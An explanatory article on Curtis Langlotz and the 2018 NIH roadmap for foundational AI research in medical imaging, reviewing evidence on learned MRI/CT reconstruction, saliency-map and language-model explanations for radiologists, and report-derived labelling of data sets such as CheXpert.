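# Curtis Langlotz and the 2018 NIH roadmap for research on AI in medical imaging

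## The 2018 workshop and its plan for foundational research

Curtis Langlotz is a professor of radiology and biomedical informatics at Stanford University. In August 2018, as director of the university's Center for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine and Imaging, he co-chaired a workshop on artificial intelligence (AI) in medical imaging at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). He later became president of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), one of the workshop's sponsors.

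Two research plans came out of the meeting. Langlotz led the writing of the first, *A Roadmap for Foundational Research on Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, which the journal *Radiology* published in April 2019. In it, Langlotz, Allen, Erickson and colleagues (2019) named five areas where they thought the field lacked the methods it needed. Foundational research here means creating new methods, before anyone tries to use them in routine care.

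### The workshop

The meeting took place on 23 and 24 August 2018 on the NIH campus in Bethesda, Maryland. The National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering (NIBIB), the part of NIH that funds imaging technology, hosted it. RSNA, the Academy for Radiology and Biomedical Imaging Research and the American College of Radiology (ACR) co-sponsored it. An announcement from the engineering society ASME, *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Workshop to Take Place August 23*, also lists the NIH institutes for cancer, ageing, and dental and craniofacial research as sponsors.

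NIBIB set three questions for the participants, according to *NIBIB teams with radiology societies on AI workshop*, a notice on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The first was what scientific and technical hurdles remained before AI in imaging was good, reproducible and trustworthy enough for clinical use. The second was how researchers could close those gaps and get past obstacles such as database "walls", which keep one hospital's images out of reach of researchers elsewhere. The third was how AI would improve the value of imaging in health care overall, which assumes that it would.

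The organisers planned from the start to publish a roadmap covering two kinds of work. The ACR's advance notice, Newswise's *ACR Data Science Institute co-sponsoring NIH workshop to produce research roadmap*, already separates foundational research from translational research, which turns a working method into a tool that hospitals can use safely in routine care. After the meeting the roadmap became two papers, as the ACR explained in Newswise's *NIH and major radiology societies release findings on accelerating advances in AI* (2019). Langlotz led the foundational paper, and his co-chair Bibb Allen, chief medical officer of the ACR's Data Science Institute, led the translational one. Physics World's *The top four priorities for AI research in medical imaging* lists the translational paper's priorities as structured use cases, data sharing, tools for validation and monitoring, and common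 standards.

### How a scan becomes a report, and how a model learns from it

A computed tomography (CT) machine sends X-rays through the body from hundreds of angles, and its detectors record how much of each beam gets through, so each reading reflects the total weakening of the beam along one line. Image reconstruction turns these raw measurements, called source data, into a picture by finding values for every point in the slice that would account for all the readings at once. In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), the source data are radio signals from hydrogen atoms in the body. Each reading measures how strongly one pattern of stripes, with a particular width and direction, contributes to the image, and a standard calculation (the inverse Fourier transform) adds the patterns together. Taking fewer readings makes an MRI scan shorter, and in CT it can lower the radiation dose. But many different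 pictures then fit the same data, and simple reconstruction methods give a noisy or streaky result.

A radiologist looks at the images, compares them with earlier scans and the patient's history, and dictates a report for the doctor who ordered the scan. Most reports are free text. The report goes into the patient's electronic record and the images go into an archive, and usually nothing connects a phrase such as "small nodule in the right upper lobe" to the spot in the image it describes.

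That missing connection matters because most of the AI under discussion at the workshop learns from labelled examples. To train a model to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, for example, researchers use images with labels such as "pneumonia present" or "pneumonia absent". The model uses millions of adjustable numbers to calculate, from each image, a probability *p* that pneumonia is present. The training program then computes a penalty, which is −ln *p* when the label is "present" and −ln(1 − *p*) when it is "absent". For an image labelled "present", an output of 0.8 gives a penalty of 0.22, while an output of 0.2 gives a penalty of 1.61. The program adjusts each number slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, then repeats the process with the next batch of images. After many rounds, researchers test the model on images that were not used in training.

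Some tasks need an annotation instead, which is a mark on the image itself. *AI in imaging*, an article on the regulation of these tools, gives the example of software that finds the boundary of the heart's left ventricle on ultrasound. Experts annotate training images for such tasks by tracing the relevant features by hand. A model trained on either labels or annotations learns to reproduce what the experts recorded, including their mistakes.

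In RSNA's *Radiology Publishes Roadmap for AI in Medical Imaging* (2019), Langlotz described the field's scientific challenges as "quite different from those facing AI generally". One comparison is with ImageNet, a public collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The roadmap's first figure shows that error rates in the annual ImageNet contest fell sharply when deep learning (training networks with many layers) arrived in 2012. Human error on the same task is about 5%.

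Medical imaging had no equivalent on that scale. Almost anyone can label a photograph of a dog, but labeling early pneumonia on a scan requires a radiologist. Scans are also private medical records, unlike the photographs available on the open web. Medical images are much larger and more varied, too. A typical network for photographs took in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 50,000 in total, while a chest CT with 300 slices of 512 by 512 pixels has nearly 79 million. Some examinations add time as a fourth dimension, such as a film of a beating heart. A single patient may also have CT, MRI and ultrasound images of the same organ, each reflecting different properties of the tissue.

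Langlotz had been working on this problem before the workshop. In slides for a 2016 retreat of Stanford IBIIS, the university's imaging informatics programme, he proposed a "Medical ImageNet", an open, searchable cloud repository of diagnostic scans from many institutions. The slides also tabulate what appears to be an existing archive of about 4.5 million examinations and 1.15 billion images, and list what the project still had to supply, including annotation, governance and links to patients' records.

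### The five priorities

The list is nearly word for word the same in RSNA's release and in NIH's *National experts chart roadmap for AI in medical imaging* (2019), and it begins with image reconstruction. Langlotz and colleagues wanted methods that work efficiently from source data and produce images "suitable for human interpretation". The problem was the trade-off between image quality and the radiation, scanning time or expensive hardware needed to achieve it. Earlier in 2018 NIBIB had announced AUTOMAP, an AI method for making better images from less information, which could lower radiation doses in CT and shorten MRI scans. ASME quotes Shumin Wang, who directed NIBIB's MRI programme, as saying that mainstream ways of reducing noise relied on expensive hardware or prolonged scanning. A learned method's training on earlier images also helps it choose among the many pictures that fit sparse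 data. Experiments must test whether it chooses correctly, especially where a patient's anatomy is unusual.

The roadmap next describes three routes to automated labelling and annotation. The first is to use software to extract labels from existing radiology reports. This takes little extra work and can be done with old archives, but radiologists may have left out findings they thought unimportant, or hedged them. The second is electronic phenotyping, which means working out from a patient's health record whether the patient has a condition. It can draw on evidence from outside the image, such as a biopsy result. The third is structured reporting, in which radiologists record their findings in fixed fields with standard terms instead of free text. This produces a label when the image is read, so less has to be inferred later, but radiologists have to change how they work to improve a data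 set that others may use.

The third priority was new learning methods for clinical images. *The 5 things radiology needs to speed up AI use* (Ridley, 2019) quotes Langlotz and colleagues on the complexity of these images, which can involve high resolution, three or four dimensions, several types of scan and several channels. Researchers often reduced the number of labels they needed by taking a pretrained model, which has already trained on broad data, and adapting it to a particular task. The broad data were usually colour photographs, which have little in common with a stack of grey CT slices, so Langlotz and colleagues called for pretrained models designed for medical images. They also wanted ways to train models across institutions with less exchange of data. The best-known of these is federated learning, in which each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients' data and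 sends only the resulting changes to the model to a central server, which combines them and returns the result.

The fourth item, explainable AI, covers methods meant to show users why a model gave its output. According to Ridley's account of the key points, systems had to be capable of "explaining or illustrating" their advice. Illustration usually means a saliency map, a coloured overlay on the parts of an image that, by some calculation, most influenced the output. Doctors need explanations to judge whether to follow advice. In Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*, Langlotz says that physicians typically override computer warnings about half the time, because they weigh each warning against everything else they know about the patient. Those warnings come from explicit rules, which a doctor can check against medical knowledge, but a neural network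 usually gives no reasons, so a radiologist who doubts its answer has little to go on. An explanation is useful only if it makes radiologists better at telling good advice from bad, and a persuasive overlay on a wrong answer could make them worse at it.

The last priority was validated methods for de-identification, together with methods for sharing data. De-identification means removing anything from images and records that could reveal who the patient is. Deleting the name is not enough, because identifying details can also appear in the file's header or in text on the image, and a face can be reconstructed from a detailed head scan. Validating a method means measuring how much identifying information it misses. Langlotz and colleagues also argued for wider sharing on grounds of fairness, because they wanted algorithms that generalise beyond places with many AI researchers.

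This item conflicts somewhat with the third, because federated learning reduces the need to move data between hospitals, while a public data set requires moving them. Both can be used to train a model, but a public data set also lets outsiders inspect the labels and compare models on the same images, which federated training alone does not. That is probably a good reason to have kept both.

### Diagnostic errors and a ten-year prediction

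Langlotz and colleagues argued that the research was urgent largely because of diagnostic errors. According to MedTech Dive, a trade news site, they reported that 3% to 6% of radiologists' image readings contain clinically important errors. At that rate, a radiologist who reads 50 examinations a day would make an average of 1.5 to 3 such errors daily. They also reported that diagnostic errors of all kinds play a role in up to 10% of patient deaths.

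The figures show room for improvement, but not how much of it AI could deliver. That depends on whether a model catches the errors that radiologists make, and on how many false alarms and new errors it adds. The 10% figure is even weaker support, because it includes diagnostic errors unrelated to imaging.

Alongside these numbers, the authors confidently predicted that "machine learning algorithms will transform clinical imaging practice over the next decade." According to MedTech Dive, they expected fewer errors, better outcomes for patients, greater efficiency and lower costs. They also wrote that machine learning research was still in its early stages. The decade runs to 2029. Because "transform" has no threshold, either a lot of change or fairly little could count as success. The four expected benefits are easier to check. The more recent article in Knowable Magazine says neural networks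 are highly accurate at tasks such as outlining lesions, but its headline still uses the future tense for the change in radiologists' jobs.

### What a consensus of experts can establish

The roadmap is an expert consensus. It is good evidence of what well-informed people with direct experience of the field believed was holding it back in 2018, but it is not a test of whether filling the gaps helps patients. One of its diagrams connects foundational research to better data sets and then to the successful deployment of AI, but each of these links is a hypothesis. The authors closed by writing that patients were "sure to benefit" from the resulting technologies, as Ridley quotes them, whereas NIH closed by writing only that patients "stand to benefit".

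According to the ACR's release on Newswise, the workshop's participants came from government, industry, academia and radiology's specialty societies. The list does not mention patients or the doctors who order scans. At least three of the paper's twelve authors held posts with the workshop's sponsors: Langlotz was a liaison to RSNA's board, Allen worked for the ACR's institute, and Krishna Kandarpa was a research director at NIBIB. RSNA also owns the journal that published the paper.

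In the month of the workshop, RSNA (2018) also announced a series of AI webinars, a contest for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays with $30,000 in prize money from the data science company Kaggle, and a new journal, *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*. These projects don't make the five priorities wrong, but the people building them were unlikely to conclude that radiology needed less AI, and NIBIB's questions did not lead them toward that conclusion.

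The roadmap's stated purpose was to prioritise research needs for laboratories, funders, societies and industry. Langlotz and colleagues numbered the five items in their abstract but did not indicate there that the numbers were a ranking. They also set no measurable targets for the items, such as a tolerable rate of leaked identities in a shared data set or a minimum accuracy for automatic labels. A funding agency with money for one project could not tell from the list whether to spend it on reconstruction or de-identification, or how to judge afterwards whether the need had been met.

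## Experiments on image reconstruction and on explanations of AI output

Researchers can test two of the roadmap's priorities, image reconstruction and explainable AI, with controlled comparisons. They can show radiologists the same anatomy in a conventional image and in one reconstructed by a neural network, and give doctors AI advice with and without an explanation.

### What a neural network replaces

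CT and MRI both fit the equation y = Ax + noise. Here x is the image, written as a long list of pixel values, y is the source data, and A is a table of numbers describing how the scanner turns an image into readings, which are totals along X-ray beams in CT and strengths of stripe patterns in MRI. As Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, explain, classical methods choose the image x that minimises

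½‖y − Ax‖² + λR(x)

The first term is the misfit, the squared difference between the actual readings and those that x would have produced without noise. R(x) is a penalty on implausible images, and λ sets its weight. One common penalty adds up the differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels, so a speckled image gets a larger penalty than one made of smooth regions.

Mathematicians designed that penalty by hand, but a neural network learns its equivalent from earlier scans. One design keeps the formula and sets R(x) = ‖x − F(x)‖², where F is a network that removes noise. An image that F barely changes gets a small penalty. Other networks, including AUTOMAP, convert source data directly into an image without the formula, which makes it harder to say what problem they have solved.

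Suppose a full MRI scan of one slice records 320 lines of source data with 320 readings each. That gives 102,400 readings for an image of 102,400 pixels, which is enough to determine the image, apart from noise. Recording only 80 lines takes about a quarter of the time and yields 25,600 readings. Any mixture of the 76,800 unrecorded stripe patterns could then be present in the image without changing the readings. The misfit term is the same for all these images, so only the penalty distinguishes them. Real scanners use several receivers at once, and the differences between their signals supply some of the missing information.

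Fast scans usually keep the middle lines, which carry broad shapes, and skip many of the outer ones, which carry fine detail. A small tear in the meniscus, the knee's cushion of cartilage, may lie mostly in the skipped lines. Images with and without the tear then fit the readings about equally well, and a network trained mostly on intact knees may produce the image without the tear. It may also add a detail that was common in its training images. Buğday and colleagues reproduce a brain image with an extra groove and a knee image that had lost the evidence of a torn meniscus, both from earlier work.

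### Radiologists' readings of faster scans

The best-known tests come from fastMRI, a project of NYU Langone Health and Facebook's AI laboratory. In *Using Deep Learning to Accelerate Knee MRI at 3 T* (2020), Recht, Zbontar and colleagues took knee scans of 108 patients, discarded part of the source data to imitate a faster scan, and used a neural network to reconstruct images from the rest. Six radiologists read both the standard images and the network's. For any feature, swapping one version for the other would have produced conflicting opinions at most 4% of the time, and all six radiologists rated the network's images higher. According to Facebook AI's *FastMRI breakthrough shows AI-accelerated MRIs interchangeable with traditional MRIs* (2020), the two readings were at least a month apart, and five of the six radiologists could not tell which images came from the network.

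The method was 1.88 times as fast as the hospital's ordinary knee scan. Facebook AI wrote that scans could run nearly four times faster, but it was comparing the method with a scan that records every line, which takes twice as long as the ordinary one. In CAI2R's *Patricia Johnson on Deep Learning MRI Aesthetics and Building Confidence*, an interview by NYU's imaging research centre, Johnson says that radiologists at first found the learned images too smooth, so the team added a little noise. This weakens the evidence from the readers' failure to tell the images apart, because noise makes an image look familiar but cannot restore lost detail.

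In *Deep Learning Reconstruction Enables Prospectively Accelerated Clinical Knee MRI* (2023), Johnson, Lin and colleagues then tested real fast scans instead of simulated ones. They scanned 170 patients twice, once with the conventional protocol and once with one that took nearly half the time. Six radiologists found the two equivalent for detecting tears and abnormal bone marrow or cartilage. In the interview, Johnson says the method might fail on knees with metal in them, because the training set contained none. She also doubts that a scan accelerated tenfold could show a small meniscal tear, because "there's just not enough data there".

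Both knee studies compared one reading of an image with another, so a tear invisible in both versions counted as agreement. In *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI*, van Lohuizen, Fransen and colleagues (2026) used biopsies to confirm the cancers. They trained a network on 312 scans from New York and tested it on 120 patients in Groningen, the Netherlands. Eight radiologists, with an average of 12 years' experience of prostate MRI, scored each patient's likelihood of significant cancer from 0 to 100. The table gives the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with cancer scores higher than one without. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

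| Speed | Time for the accelerated images | AUROC, accelerated images alone | AUROC, with standard diffusion images added | Perceived quality (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full scan | 3:18–8:40 min | 0.86 | 0.88 | 2.74 |
| Threefold | 1:06–2:53 min | 0.82 | 0.86 | 2.84 |
| Sixfold | 0:33–1:27 min | 0.80 | 0.85 | 2.81 |

The fall from 0.86 to 0.80 was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but this does not show that the scans are equivalent. Only 25 of the 120 patients had significant cancer, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the full and sixfold scans ran from a gain of 0.05 to a loss of 0.12. The radiologists rated the faster images slightly better overall, so if accuracy did fall, their ratings of image quality did not reflect it.

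The design also tested the network's ability to estimate missing data less severely than the speeds suggest. The original scans had measured each line three times and averaged the results. Van Lohuizen and colleagues simulated both faster versions from these scans. For the threefold version, they kept one of the three measurements, which adds noise but loses no lines. Only the sixfold version also halved the number of lines. They call for prospective studies.

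Some recent studies are prospective but measure less. In *Deep Learning HASTE for Upper Abdominal MRI*, published in December 2025 by a team that included employees of the scanner manufacturer Siemens, readers rated their diagnostic confidence at 4.6 for the learned images and 3.9 for the standard ones. These ratings don't establish accuracy, because a smooth image with a missing lesion could also raise confidence. Two readers may also disagree about the same images. *Accelerating Stroke MRI With Diffusion Probabilistic Models Through Large‐Scale Pre‐Training* (2026) tested the use of a diffusion model, a type of network best known for generating pictures, to reconstruct images from scans run at twice the normal speed. One neuroradiologist, who read scans of 80 patients, scored the learned images higher on several measures. The other, who read 21, found no significant difference except in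 noise, where the standard images did better.

### Searching for the worst case

Reader studies of this size can easily miss a rare failure. Even if the network had erased nothing in any of the 170 knee patients, the true rate of erased details could still be as high as about 1.8% (the upper 95% confidence limit). Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, looked for failures directly. Their program took a network f and searched for a tiny change r to the image that made the difference between f(y + Ar) and f(y) as large as possible.

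They tested six networks, four for MRI and two for CT. A small heart shape that they had added to a brain image gradually vanished from AUTOMAP's reconstruction as the changes grew. With another network, a change too small to see produced false structures that a doctor could mistake for anatomy. They also added card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT" to images as stand-ins for small tumours. One CT network, trained only on pictures of ellipses, lost these details completely. Three of the networks produced worse images when given more source data than in training.

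Antun and colleagues ran classical methods on the same altered data and found them stable. That comparison favored the classical methods, because the program had designed the tiny changes to break the networks. In *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (2021), Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel found that well-chosen changes could disrupt classical methods too. They concluded that networks gave better images without being less robust. A later review, *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024), found no conclusive evidence that networks were more sensitive to worst-case changes than classical methods were.

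Reconstruction networks are still vulnerable to small changes in their input. Using the fastMRI knee and brain data, Buğday and colleagues found tiny changes that made two networks draw a short white line in the middle of a scan while leaving the rest largely unchanged. One was a variational network, the type that Recht and colleagues had used. On brain images, its altered and unaltered reconstructions had an average structural similarity of 0.98, where 1 means identical. Standard quality scores could not reliably distinguish the images with false lines from the others.

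Buğday and colleagues infer that ordinary noise can easily cause such errors, but their experiment does not establish this, because its 150-step search finds a pattern that a scanner would be very unlikely to produce by chance. The failure of the quality scores is more worrying, since developers use the same scores to choose between networks.

### How a saliency map works and where it points

Most tests of explainable AI in imaging concern saliency maps. *On the Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (Reyes, Meier and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways to make one. The simpler way is to cover a patch of the image, run the model again and see how far its output falls. If covering part of the left lung cuts the probability of pneumonia from 0.90 to 0.40, that patch gets a strong colour on the map. The other way uses gradients. For each pixel, the software calculates how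 quickly the model's score for "pneumonia present" would change if the pixel became slightly brighter.

A popular variant called Grad-CAM applies the gradient calculation to a late layer of the network. That layer contains a set of small grids, F₁, F₂ and so on, each of which records where some learned pattern occurs in the image. The software averages the gradient of s over each grid to get a weight w, and then calculates

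map = max(0, w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + …)

It stretches the resulting grid over the original image. For a 224 by 224 pixel input, the grid often has only 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels and the map cannot outline anything small.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022, compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten chest X-ray findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding to set the standard, and a separate group outlined the same findings to show how closely humans agree. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but its overlap with the standard was on average 26.6% worse than the second group's. On a looser test, which required only that the saliency map's strongest point fall inside the outline, the gap was 29.4%.

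The gap in overlap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for lung lesions, which are often small, at 76.2%. For support devices such as tubes and wires, the model's AUROC was 0.969, yet the strongest point on Grad-CAM's heat map fell on the device only 36% of the time. Grad-CAM had better overlap than the radiologists for two findings, collapsed lung tissue and consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material).

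A map in the wrong place can mean that the method describes the model badly or that the model relied on the wrong place. Saporta and colleagues could not tell which. Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli, Bagci and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, therefore distinguish a plausible explanation, which matches what a doctor expects, from a faithful one, which reflects what the model computed. They cite an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced a model's learned numbers with random ones. Several methods still produced similar maps, which mainly traced edges and textures in the image. Durak and colleagues also cite a mammography study in which Grad-CAM's strongest point fell inside the lesion 41% of the time.

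### Explanations and wrong advice

Even a flawed explanation might help if it made doctors more likely to reject bad advice. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) found that explanations raised clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments, and that 23 of 34 studies reported better diagnostic performance. The more informative experiments have separate results for cases where the model was wrong.

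One small study tested heat maps on photographs of faces from which participants identified genetic syndromes. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025) reports that wrong predictions either had no significant effect on participants' answers or misled them. Participants' confidence fell by 0.154 after a wrong prediction with a heat map and by 0.056 after one without. Supporters of explanation would hope for this larger drop with heat maps, but the margins of error were large.

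Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) reported the newer and larger experiment in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups and gave each person 20 cases with CT or MRI images. One group worked alone. The others saw advice from OpenAI's language model GPT-4 in one of three forms: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

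Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped doctors spot and correct the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw the list still gave that answer 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the justification was also wrong. Radiologists followed wrong advice 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time with only a diagnosis, so the reasoning gave no visible extra protection over no explanation.

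Much of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning may have come from GPT-4 being more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning. It was right in 80% of cases when it did so and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. Radiologists also accepted correct advice somewhat more often when they saw the reasoning. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. That analysis removed many informative cases, so it does not rule out a benefit. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models will make different and probably fewer mistakes.

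### The dispute over explanations

Reyes and colleagues argue that explanations let doctors check a model against medical knowledge, which gives them better grounds for trusting it. Durak and colleagues describe how some models for detecting collapsed lungs had learned to recognise the chest drains that doctors insert to treat the condition. Such a model looks accurate in tests but can miss patients who have not yet been treated, who most need a diagnosis. An explanation such as a heat map centred on the drain would reveal the problem.

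Critics reply that doctors cannot use a method that often points to the wrong place to decide whether to believe the model about one patient. In Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'*, the team that compared seven methods says that saliency maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions". Durak and colleagues report a broader objection, that an explanation produced after the model has reached its answer may never show how it did so. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and on this view rigorous testing, including external validation on patients from other hospitals, protects patients better than explanations do.

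The two sides are partly discussing different uses of heat maps. A developer who looks at maps from a thousand X-rays can notice that many centre on chest drains, even if a fair number of the maps are wrong. A radiologist with one patient and one map can't look for such a pattern, so the critics have a stronger argument there. Testing also has a limitation, because a trial might show that a model is wrong 5% of the time without showing which patients make up the 5%.

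Other forms of explanation may be more useful than heat maps. Durak and colleagues describe systems that show similar past cases, and methods that test whether a model responds to concepts radiologists already use, such as the spiky margin of a lung nodule. A model's uncertainty can also be estimated, for example by training several networks separately and flagging the patient for human review when their outputs differ widely. This helps radiologists decide when to be suspicious of an output, although it doesn't explain the output. It can still fail on unfamiliar images if all the networks make the same mistake.

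The evidence for these alternatives is encouraging but modest. The 2026 systematic review cites a study in which example-based explanations raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with plain AI advice and 82.7% when the advice included an explanation. With explanations, 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change.

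All these experiments measured only image quality or diagnostic accuracy. *Advancing MRI Reconstruction*, a 2025 systematic review, notes that measures of image quality may not track clinical outcomes. Radiologists' accuracy is a closer measure, but it still doesn't show whether patients benefit. A faster scan might help patients by shortening a waiting list even if radiologists read it no better, or harm them through one missed cancer in a thousand. Finding out would require a trial that randomly assigned patients to the fast or the standard scan, then compared missed cancers, unnecessary biopsies and time until treatment.

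## Labelled images: how data sets are labelled, reused and shared

Automated labelling, pretrained models and data sharing were all ways to address researchers' shortage of labelled images. Few controlled experiments have tested these approaches, so most of the evidence comes from the data sets and models that researchers later built.

### Turning a report into a label

*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019), which Langlotz co-authored, appeared three months before the roadmap. It released 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients, with labels for 14 observations such as pneumonia and fractures. The X-rays were all taken at Stanford Hospital between 2002 and 2017.

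The labels came from a program that searched the summary at the end of each radiologist's report. It looked for phrases that radiologists use for each observation, then compared the surrounding words with rules for uncertainty and negation. If no rule matched, it counted the observation as present. For pneumonia, it worked like this:

| Wording of the report | What the program does | Label |
|---|---|---|
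| "no pneumonia" | Finds the term and matches a negation rule | Negative |
| "cannot exclude pneumonia" | Finds the term and matches an uncertainty rule | Uncertain |
| No mention of pneumonia | Finds nothing | Blank |

A program that checked for negation first would label "cannot exclude pneumonia" as negative, because "exclude pneumonia" matches a negation rule. Irvin and colleagues therefore ran one set of uncertainty rules before the negation rules and another after them.

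A blank is ambiguous, because the radiologist may have seen no pneumonia or may have been asked about something else. Yet the paper's counts for pneumonia in the training set (4,576 positive, 15,658 uncertain and 167,407 negative) add up to all 187,641 examinations, so the negatives must include the blanks.

Uncertain pneumonia labels outnumber positive ones by more than three to one, so a model's training depends heavily on how researchers treat them. Irvin and colleagues tried several ways of handling uncertain labels. For atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), counting them as positive gave an AUROC of 0.858, against 0.811 when they were counted as negative. For consolidation, counting them as negative did better, with 0.932 against 0.899, though that difference could be due to chance. Radiologists often write "atelectasis versus consolidation", and the labelling program marked both as uncertain.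 Other radiologists who looked at such images often decided that the patient had atelectasis and no consolidation.

Two radiologists labelled 1,000 reports by hand to measure the program's errors. The F1 score combines the share of the program's detections that were correct with the share of true cases it detected, and a perfect score is 1. The program's average F1 scores across the observations were 0.948 for detecting mentions, 0.899 for negation and 0.770 for uncertainty.

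Those scores measure how well the labels match the text of the report, but a label can match the text and still be wrong about the image. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two experts looked at 120 CheXpert images. One disagreed with the labels on 61 images and the other on 60. At least one disagreed on 70, and both disagreed on 51. The experts also checked MIMIC-CXR, a similar public collection, where the written report usually supported them against the label, so much of the error in that collection arose when software extracted labels from reports that described the image correctly. Disagreement on this scale is hard to dismiss, although two readers and 120 images are too few to give an error rate for a whole data set.

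### Annotation by hand

In the month of the workshop, RSNA announced a pneumonia-detection contest. It needed boxes drawn on the images, which radiology reports do not contain. *Augmenting the National Institutes of Health Chest Radiograph Dataset with Expert Annotations* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes how 18 radiologists from 16 institutions annotated 30,000 chest X-rays from an older NIH collection over about six months. They drew a box around each area that might be pneumonia and rated how likely it was.

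Three radiologists read each of 4,527 images, and most of the rest had only one reader. Of the images with three readers, 1,380 (30%) went to a further expert because there was no majority or because one reader had drawn a box where the other two saw nothing suspicious. When boxes overlapped enough, Shih and colleagues kept only the overlapping area. As a result, boxes averaged 51,063 pixels in the test set and 77,663 in the training set. A model that had learned the training annotations perfectly would have drawn boxes about 50% too large for the test set.

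The readers also had no access to the patients' histories. Doctors confirm pneumonia with symptoms, vital signs and laboratory tests, and an X-ray can show only a patch that is consistent with it. Electronic phenotyping could supply the missing evidence with a rule that might require a fever, a raised white-cell count and a prescription for antibiotics within two days of the X-ray. But such a rule can be circular. If the doctor prescribed the antibiotics because the radiologist had reported pneumonia, the prescription adds no independent evidence, whereas a positive sputum culture would.

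Structured reporting would avoid much of this guesswork, but radiologists have been slow to adopt it. In RSNA's *Daily Bulletin*, Klenske still describes unstructured reports as an "ongoing challenge" for research and AI development.

### What language models changed

Large language models have made free text much less of an obstacle to labelling. Adam Flanders, one of the roadmap's authors, reviewed the change with Peng and other specialists in *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation* (2025). They explain that researchers used to train a separate language model for each labelling task, but can now give a general model the reports and a written instruction. This also makes it practical to label many more conditions. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) used a language model to help build a labelling program for 76 kinds of abnormality,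 while an earlier program of the same type covered 13.

Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, tested newer models on CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT scans. Radiologists labelled 100 randomly chosen reports for 18 abnormalities. Measured against the radiologists' labels, the collection's original labels had an average F1 score of 93.8%, compared with 95.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 96.0% for a majority vote of three language models. The gain is small, partly because the original labels were already good.

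The improvement was much larger for enlarged lymph nodes, which matter in judging how far lung cancer has spread. Across some 24,000 reports, GPT-5.4 and the original labels agreed 96.4% of the time overall but only 79.4% on enlarged lymph nodes. Radiologists reviewed 99 of these disagreements in which only one label fitted the report, and judged GPT-5.4's label correct in 91. Some reports had apparently been labelled abnormal originally for any mention of small lymph nodes.

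High overall accuracy can hide such problems, because most patients lack most conditions. *Med-AR* (2026) used seven language models to label chest X-ray reports, and all seven marked the finding absent in about 98% of the report-finding pairs. A program that always answered "absent" would therefore look very accurate. Small error rates also add up across the labels in a report. *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025), a study of German reports on arm and hand X-rays, found that single labels were 98.1% to 99.0% accurate, but only 74% to 86% of reports had every label right. If each label is right 98.5% of the time and errors are independent, a report with 15 labels is entirely correct about 80% of the time.

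Researchers who use language models must also decide, as CheXpert's creators did, how to label findings that a radiologist only suspected or did not mention. Yamagishi and colleagues instructed their model to mark suspected findings as present and unmentioned ones as absent. This convention is reasonable, but it removes the distinction between seeing pneumonia and suspecting it. Even a model that interprets reports more accurately cannot recover a finding that the radiologist missed.

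### Models pretrained on medical images

Pretrained models reduce the need for labels, but network designs made for photographs work poorly on large medical scans. A transformer, a common type of network, cuts an image into patches and compares every patch with every other. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches 16 pixels wide, gives 196 patches and about 38,000 comparisons. A chest CT with 300 slices of 512 by 512 pixels, cut into blocks 16 pixels on each side, gives about 19,000 blocks and more than 360 million comparisons. Designers must reduce that number without missing a nodule that occupies part of one block.

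Much pretraining now needs no labels of the kind described above. In one common method, the training program takes a batch of images with their reports and computes a score *s* for how well each image fits each report. The penalty for an image is

−ln(e^s(own report) ÷ sum of e^s over all reports in the batch)

With three reports, an image that scores 2 with its own report and 0 with the other two has a penalty of 0.24, compared with 1.10 if all three scores are equal. To reduce the penalty, the network has to learn what distinguishes one patient's image and report from another's.

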